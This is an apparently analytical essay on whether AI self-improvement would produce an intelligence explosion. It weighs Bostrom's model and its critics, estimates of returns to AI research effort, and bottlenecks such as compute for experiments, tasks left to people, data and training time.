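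*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes the results of Bostrom's worked example. Before the crossover, constant human effort doubles the AI's capability every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, to halve each time capability doubles. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the humans, and its contribution then grows in proportion to its capability. Capability doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

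The table shows what happens if the same AI leaves the crossover at the same speed, but recalcitrance behaves differently afterwards.

| Recalcitrance as capability rises | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
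| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

The time to the first doubling varies only by a factor of two, but a thousandfold rise takes between 18 months and two thousand years. An early burst of progress would therefore be weak evidence of how far the rise would go. Even Bostrom's example is not a fast takeoff by his definitions. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, he calls a rise over months or years "moderate".

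Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A system that has just learned to read well could absorb a whole library, its owners could buy it much more hardware, or one missing insight might make everything else work. Commenters in the reading group replied that a competent project would have used the hardware and the library before reaching the human level, and that such gains come only once. But another commenter suggested that a less capable system might be unable to read at all, and so gain nothing from the library until late in its development. Language models have mostly developed as the sceptics would expect, because developers trained them on much of the public internet while they were still far less capable than people.

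### Objections to any sustained acceleration

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that growth would keep accelerating until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model, it became infinite in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

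Thorstad thinks sustained acceleration is so unusual that only strong evidence could justify expecting it, and that most of the available evidence is against it. Discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. He also expects bottlenecks and physical constraints to slow the process.

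He finds Chalmers's example of Turing unconvincing. It is a single case from the beginning of computer science, when there were still many easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Turing may also have had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, in which case intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

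Thorstad argues that the history of chips contradicts Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls, because each doubling of transistor counts took more and more effort. But recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed per unit of capability, not per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold. Effort rose 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 160,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, this record would support something close to Bostrom's assumption.

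Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. This claim is more persuasive. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. These results depend on the scale used to measure performance, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows, but anyone who assumes that doubling computing power doubles intelligence still has to justify it.

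François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making more. The number of scientists and the computing available to them have grown exponentially, but in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear. If he is right, machines that join this process may only sustain its current pace.

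Believers in an explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The returns to research effort (r) measure whether it does. A company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher in minutes, whereas training a human scientist takes over 20 years. Yudkowsky would add that science has never improved the scientists' own brains. These replies explain why AI might be an exception but don't show that it is. Thorstad's objection is also weaker against a modest rise in intelligence. He accepts that falling research productivity may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, so a system somewhat better than people could still arrive quickly.

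### Objections to a leap by one system

Hanson, often listed among the sceptics, expects a much greater acceleration than most economists do. In a 1998 model, he predicted that the world economy would double every month to every year once machines could do human work, compared with a little over every 20 years now. In his debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he disputed only that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. He expected progress to come from many small innovations in many places, which would spread as companies sell products, copy each other and hire each other's staff.

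Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. The American inventor Douglas Engelbart had tried something like this in the 1960s. His laboratory produced the computer mouse and an early form of online collaboration, but it didn't take over the computer industry, and other companies developed his ideas further. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't make their users more intelligent, and that an AI improving its own thinking might gain more by working alone than by trading.

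How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI capability doubles every year, a project that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. A worldwide acceleration of the kind Hanson expects could turn a small lead into a huge one, unless rivals can copy the leader's improvements almost as quickly as the leader makes them.

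The other half of Chollet's essay is also about an isolated machine. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus would probably achieve little. He added that no individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, and that what looks like one person's brilliance comes mostly from tools and knowledge civilisation accumulated over thousands of years. This is a good reason to doubt that a program confined to a laboratory could make itself superintelligent just by thinking, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI systems could accelerate progress if they have learned from civilisation's writings, use its tools and work together in large numbers.

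Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at research. The slightly worse one will already have sped up research and changed the economy by the time the better one arrives. Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in history.

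Christiano also responded to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for inventing and sharing technology, so they were much worse at technology than animals with brains that size could have been. When evolution began to favour those skills in our ancestors, they could make large gains quickly. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to miss gains that large.

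This argument is weakest for technologies that hardly work until they cross some threshold. When Fermi's team pulled a control rod out another 12 inches, the reaction in their reactor kept growing instead of levelling off. If one company crossed a similar threshold in AI before its rivals did, the slightly worse system might not have been very useful. Progress can also be continuous and still fast, as in Bostrom's 18-month curve, which has no jumps.

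Hanson's and Christiano's arguments are compatible with acceleration, as is Chollet's point about civilisation. Only Thorstad's arguments and Chollet's claim about linear progress would, if correct, rule out sustained acceleration by the whole industry.

### What has happened since 2020

Large training runs have driven much of the recent progress in AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Software has improved too, mostly through many small changes and less through breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectations better than the idea of a small team with one decisive insight. The part of Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI buys or steals time on other people's servers would also be harder, because training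 a successor by present methods would take some of the largest data centres in the world. The AI could still use smaller ones to run copies of itself or look for better algorithms.

The leading companies have also stayed close together, at least in some fields. OpenAI and Anthropic both produced new 3-SAT algorithms in 2026, and they released their proofs of the 1979 conjecture on the same day. Neither could have had a long lead in that kind of mathematics.

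Other expectations have proved less accurate. Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and Chalmers thought in 2010 that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than hardware. Developers instead got surprisingly general abilities by training fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data. Hanson expected ability to come from a large stock of knowledge and many special-purpose parts. Today's models need the knowledge, but a single network can write programs, translate and prove theorems. This also counts against Chollet's view that all intelligence is highly specialised.

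El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that the record from 2023 to 2025 refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion. He found no system that had kept improving itself without human help, and he credits human researchers with every major advance in design. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

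The test scores are poor evidence of a slowdown, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The absence of self-improvement is stronger evidence against predictions of an explosion by 2025. But in Bostrom's model, growth is steady until AI does about half the work, so both sides would predict smooth progress in years when people did nearly all of it. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the automation of AI research had only just begun.

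Judging by the record, an acceleration would probably start at several large companies that use similar methods, and they would all speed up at about the same time. One of them could still pull far ahead, but only if progress became so fast that its rivals could no longer catch up by copying.

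## When does the self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Self-improvement speeds up if AI adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if it doesn't. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model.

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of papers needed triples with each doubling while the number of researchers only doubles, so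 progress fades.

If the number of papers needed per doubling rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the first doubling still takes two months, but the next takes one and a half and the one after that just over one. Every later doubling would happen within eight months of the start. Between these cases, if each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

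### The standard model

Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of research labour, adjusted for how good and fast the researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A fixed workforce could improve software by the same percentage every year if β were 0, but that percentage falls as software gets better if β is above 0.

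When people do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation, AI supplies all the labour, and Chan and colleagues assume that E = k × A for some constant k. Their reason depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently software runs, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, doubling it gives them a more capable model for the same amount of computing. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the more capable model is worth twice as many researchers, which they admit is questionable.

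Replacing E with k × A gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. In their example, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples while software doubles, and 1.7 if the number of papers rises by half.

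The size of the workforce is a separate question from r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

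This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computation to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But later efficiency gains would reduce the computation they need.

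A sudden increase in the workforce would raise the speed of research once. Whether research then kept accelerating would depend on r.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

In their main example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76% as long (1/1.31). They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency.

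The table compares their example with two others that start at the same speed. The last column uses λ = 1 and β = 1.43, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 6.1 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 8.2 months |
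| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.8 months |
| Ninth | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 4 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 3.4 years | 14.6 years |

If r is 1.39, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Software would then improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

The model stops being realistic soon afterwards. As in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so software quality would become infinite about 19 months from the start, two months after reaching a tenfold pace of improvement. The 20th doubling would take 19 hours and the 30th little more than one hour. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

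Whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that it does not if dA/dt is proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A, although growth is still faster than exponential. Both equations could describe the first year or two about equally well.

Even when r is below 1, progress can be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and full automation shortens the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the loop is fading throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. They think this may be similar to the present yearly improvement from software and hardware combined, though it would begin from a much higher starting point.

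Chan and colleagues leave out any such jump because they start their calculation at today's pace. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5 and λ and β stayed the same, the further tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

### Why the 17 months are less certain than r

The value of r depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on their difference, so two pairs of exponents with the same r can give very different timetables.

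A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although larger teams usually duplicate some work. Chan and colleagues took their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 on research effort unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to determine λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

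The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, but lowers both exponents.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings before the pace is tenfold | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 24 | 44 months |

With λ at 0.5, software would have to become more than ten million times better before progress was ten times faster. So with an r of 1.39, an explosion could take a year and a half or nearly four years. If software hit its limits first, progress might never become ten times faster.

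### How large is r?

To estimate r, researchers have to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for three fields of AI in an analysis published through Epoch AI. They had no direct record of research labour, so they used the number of papers published in each field, from a public database called OpenAlex. For software quality, they used earlier estimates of how quickly the computing needed to reach a given performance had fallen.

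Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, though its lower end is close to 1, and the other two include values at which the loop would fade.

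Eth and Davidson list earlier estimates of r for related fields, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. These fields are less relevant to today's AI, but the estimates show how much r can vary between kinds of software.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research labour. Many people who train models at AI companies publish nothing, and ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers misses that research, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

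Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, where 0.69 is a doubling, they put annual growth at 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, so the combined research input grew at about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew at 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. For the same language models, changing the measure of effort lowers r from well above 1 to just below it.

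OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which this measure leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would therefore lower the measured growth of research input and raise r.

Growing computing power is a reason to think that r is lower than estimated. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so part of what looks like better software may depend on having more chips, and the stock of chips stays roughly constant in a software intelligence explosion. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the effect could be huge. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help at any scale contributed only the remaining factor of 2.6.

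Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and ignore later improvements, such as software that helps the model use tools or extra training on particular skills. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised performance as much as using five times more training compute would. Better models may also be worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers, because one exceptional researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

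Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the equation mainly where growth was a few percent a year, while growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. Ho and Whitfill argue that analyzing old data further will achieve little and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. They also estimate that a fixed supply of computing for experiments could reduce r to a third of its apparent value, which would put all their central estimates below 1.

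The historical record is therefore weak evidence for acceleration. Most central estimates of r are above 1, but a reasonable change in how researchers measure effort can put r below 1.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

The standard model uses one number for software quality, so it treats more AI researchers and better AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

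Ord makes a similar criticism of models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He still thinks these models give a useful lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Tadepalli separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing on those tasks. In this model, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, even if most people would call it more capable.

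Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for the missing work, and automating half the tasks at most doubles output. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows up to a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows about 370-fold. Without further automation, output stops at that limit however efficient AI becomes.

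Capability alone isn't enough either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company only spreads the same computing over more tasks, and never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour.

Acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each, and the smaller one determines what happens in the long run.

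AI efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07. In the model, reducing this ratio by about 6%, to roughly 1, would stop self-sustaining acceleration, however fast capability improved.

For capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the longest tasks AI models can complete about half the time. If half of all research work consists of long tasks, a model that can do only short ones leaves that half to people. Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this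 progress that came from more computing, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

That looks well above 1, but it depends on METR's tests having a similar mix of short and long tasks to real AI research. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, 49% led to a software intelligence explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of such an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor.

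A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves disagree more than those of any other input. The four that Tadepalli combines range from 1.09-fold a year, for Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent gains, to 3.2-fold. Using the lowest estimate alone, r for efficiency would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade almost at once. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

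The model has two large gaps. It includes computing for running AI researchers but none for their experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small. If AI took over every task, the human limit would disappear, and the standard model, which assumes full automation, would fit better.

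### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

A company can make rapid progress just by hiring more people and buying more chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop. He measures the strength with a reproduction number, R, which works like the k in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor:

R = χ × a / σ

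Here a is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, not the ease of substitution between tasks. Like neutrons in the reactor, improvements multiply if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In the standard model of full automation, which has no delays, R is the same as r.

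Extra money or staff makes each round of research faster, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change R. A steep rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence that the loop sustains itself. People could also miss a self-sustaining loop at first, because just after R passes 1 the acceleration is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress. The acceleration need not begin at any particular level of intelligence.

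As in the reactor, the delay between rounds matters too. With R at 1.2, a small gain can grow by at most 20% per round, even if research is almost instant. Over a year, the gain grows by 44% if each round takes six months, and almost ninefold if each round takes one month.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can form a self-sustaining loop together when none could alone. With two similar companies, for example, an improvement at one might lead to further improvement 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other, which copies its ideas or hires its staff. Each company would have an R of 0.7 by itself, but together they would have an R of 1.1. Someone who saw data from only one company could therefore conclude that the loop is fading while the industry as a whole is accelerating. Secrecy between companies would weaken this effect.

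### Is there enough room for software to improve?

An r above 1 matters only if it lasts long enough. The 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would make software about 360 times better (2.6 orders of magnitude). This is much less than Forethought's rough estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated that once AI can do all AI research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings. Using a range of values for this and other inputs, they found about a 60% chance that software progress after full automation would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten.

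Those percentages depend heavily on how much room software has to improve, and there is very little evidence about that. Davidson said he asked various people to guess how far software might surpass the brain's efficiency, then had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should probably be wider, which would make both very small and very large explosions more likely.

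If research gets harder as software approaches the limit, r could drop below 1 long before software gets there. In one of Burtsev's examples, the strength of the loop falls steadily as the room for improvement runs out. If Chan and colleagues' figures followed this pattern, r would start at 1.39, and progress would be fastest when r fell to 1, after software had used 28% of the available orders of magnitude.

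| Room for software to improve | Improvement before progress starts to slow | Fastest pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.3 times |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 3.3 orders of magnitude | 5 times |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 4.5 orders of magnitude | 9 times |

Under this assumption, the pace never becomes ten times faster, even with the largest estimate of the room for improvement. If r instead stayed near 1.39 until software was close to its limit, even the smallest estimate would be more than enough for a tenfold pace. The historical data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they come from a period when software was presumably still far from any limit. Burtsev also notes that a major scientific advance could move the limit or strengthen the loop, so a fading loop could speed up again.

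## What could hold the loop back?

The standard growth equation includes only one obstacle to progress, that ideas get harder to find. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, people to do whatever AI can't, data to learn from, and time. If any of these runs short, progress could fade even if r is above 1.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training or running models. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers keeps rising while the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so each has less computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for having fewer experiments.

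Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Mechanical diggers and labourers are substitutes, because a builder who is short of diggers can hire more people with shovels. Cars and drivers are complements, since a taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

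The table shows how much more research a company gets from a larger workforce if its computing for experiments stays fixed, assuming that labour and computing have equal weight.

| σ between researchers and computing | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
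| close to 0 | no increase | no increase |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, the fixed stock of chips weakens the loop but doesn't cap it.

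Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and a company responds by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. Their main estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and computing strong substitutes.

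They then assumed that useful experiments must grow in step with a company's largest training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

The two results differ because they interpret the same history using different assumptions about the size of a useful experiment. Suppose a company has 100 times as much computing per researcher as it had a few years ago. If a useful experiment is still the same size, each researcher can run 100 times as many, and the company has come to rely more on experiments relative to people. If a useful experiment has become 100 times larger, each researcher runs only as many as before, and there has been no such shift. More efficient software doesn't remove the shortage of computing if experiments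 have to keep up with training runs, because it makes both more powerful by the same factor.

Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. If their ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, neither result would change, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both, especially the lower one. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven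 others, calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

AI researchers might get round the shortage by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, though nobody knows how well this will work as the largest models grow. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from runs a thousandth of the size gives a company 1,000 times as many experiments, but this is a one-off gain, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs for the loop to continue. AI could also choose more carefully which experiments to run, or look for improvements that don't need experiments.

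### Tasks left to people

Suppose 1,000 researchers spend 5% of their time on tasks that AI can't do, such as judging which results are worth following up. If AI did the other 95% instantly, all 1,000 could move to those tasks, which used to get the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers. Research would then go 20 times faster, but no faster than that without more staff.

The same arithmetic limits how much AI can speed up drug development if trials take as long as before. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this arithmetic, known in computer design as Amdahl's law, to scientific progress in general. If AI does 95% of the work and does it 10 times faster than people, research as a whole goes 6.9 times faster. If AI does that work 100 times faster, research goes 16.8 times faster. Beyond a certain point, making AI faster at the work it already does adds very little.

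The 20-fold limit assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. In Tadepalli's model it partly can, so leaving 5% of tasks to people would allow research output to grow about 2,200-fold. The share left to people may also shrink, and under Amdahl's law the maximum speed-up doubles each time that share halves.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks of this kind don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Their condition is that technological and economic feedback together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Technological feedback includes progress in one field of research speeding up another, while economic feedback arises because higher output pays for more research.

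Cunningham and colleagues give a version of this condition for AI in which the strengths of the separate routes add up, much as they do for Burtsev's two companies. Spending extra revenue on chips and data could therefore sustain an acceleration that automated research couldn't sustain alone.

This shows what could happen in a model, but not how fast companies will automate the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back research.

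Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Someone who measured progress during a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

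### Data that takes time to collect

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and examples from experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way round this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks each one, and the model learns from the successes. Much of AI research allows the same approach, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the next model learns faster.

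Biology often depends on slower feedback. If a computer can test a piece of code in one minute, an AI system can make more than 500,000 attempts in a year, each informed by the last. If an experiment on living cells takes two weeks, the system gets only 26 rounds. A bigger laboratory could run thousands of experiments at once, but the system would still have to wait two weeks for the results before using them to design the next round. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents a model in which the speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

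A shortage of data might therefore affect AI research less than other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter for the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while AI's ability to run a company or develop a drug improved at an ordinary pace. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make present types of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the results. The outcome would be an intelligence explosion in some fields without superintelligence as most people understand it.

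The shortage may also be less serious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that most progress in algorithms has come from making better use of the same data. If that continues, developers will need less new data for each improvement. Skills learned in fields where results can be checked quickly could carry over to other fields, and wider use of AI would generate more data to learn from.

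### Time between rounds

Some steps take time however many researchers and chips a company has. According to Chan and colleagues, the most important is probably the training run, which can last three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new three-month run, a company could complete only four rounds a year. For software to improve ten times as fast as in their main example, doubling every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months, each new model would then need software about 100 times better than the last one's.

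Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model with extra training and better tools. They could also shorten training runs with more efficient software. If training became 100 times more efficient, a 90-day run would take less than a day, but it would produce a model no more capable than the old one. A company would have to divide each gain in efficiency between shorter runs and better models. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either approach can go.

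Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. The standard equation omits this time, since in it every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord shows that the equation can reach infinity at a finite date because of this omission.

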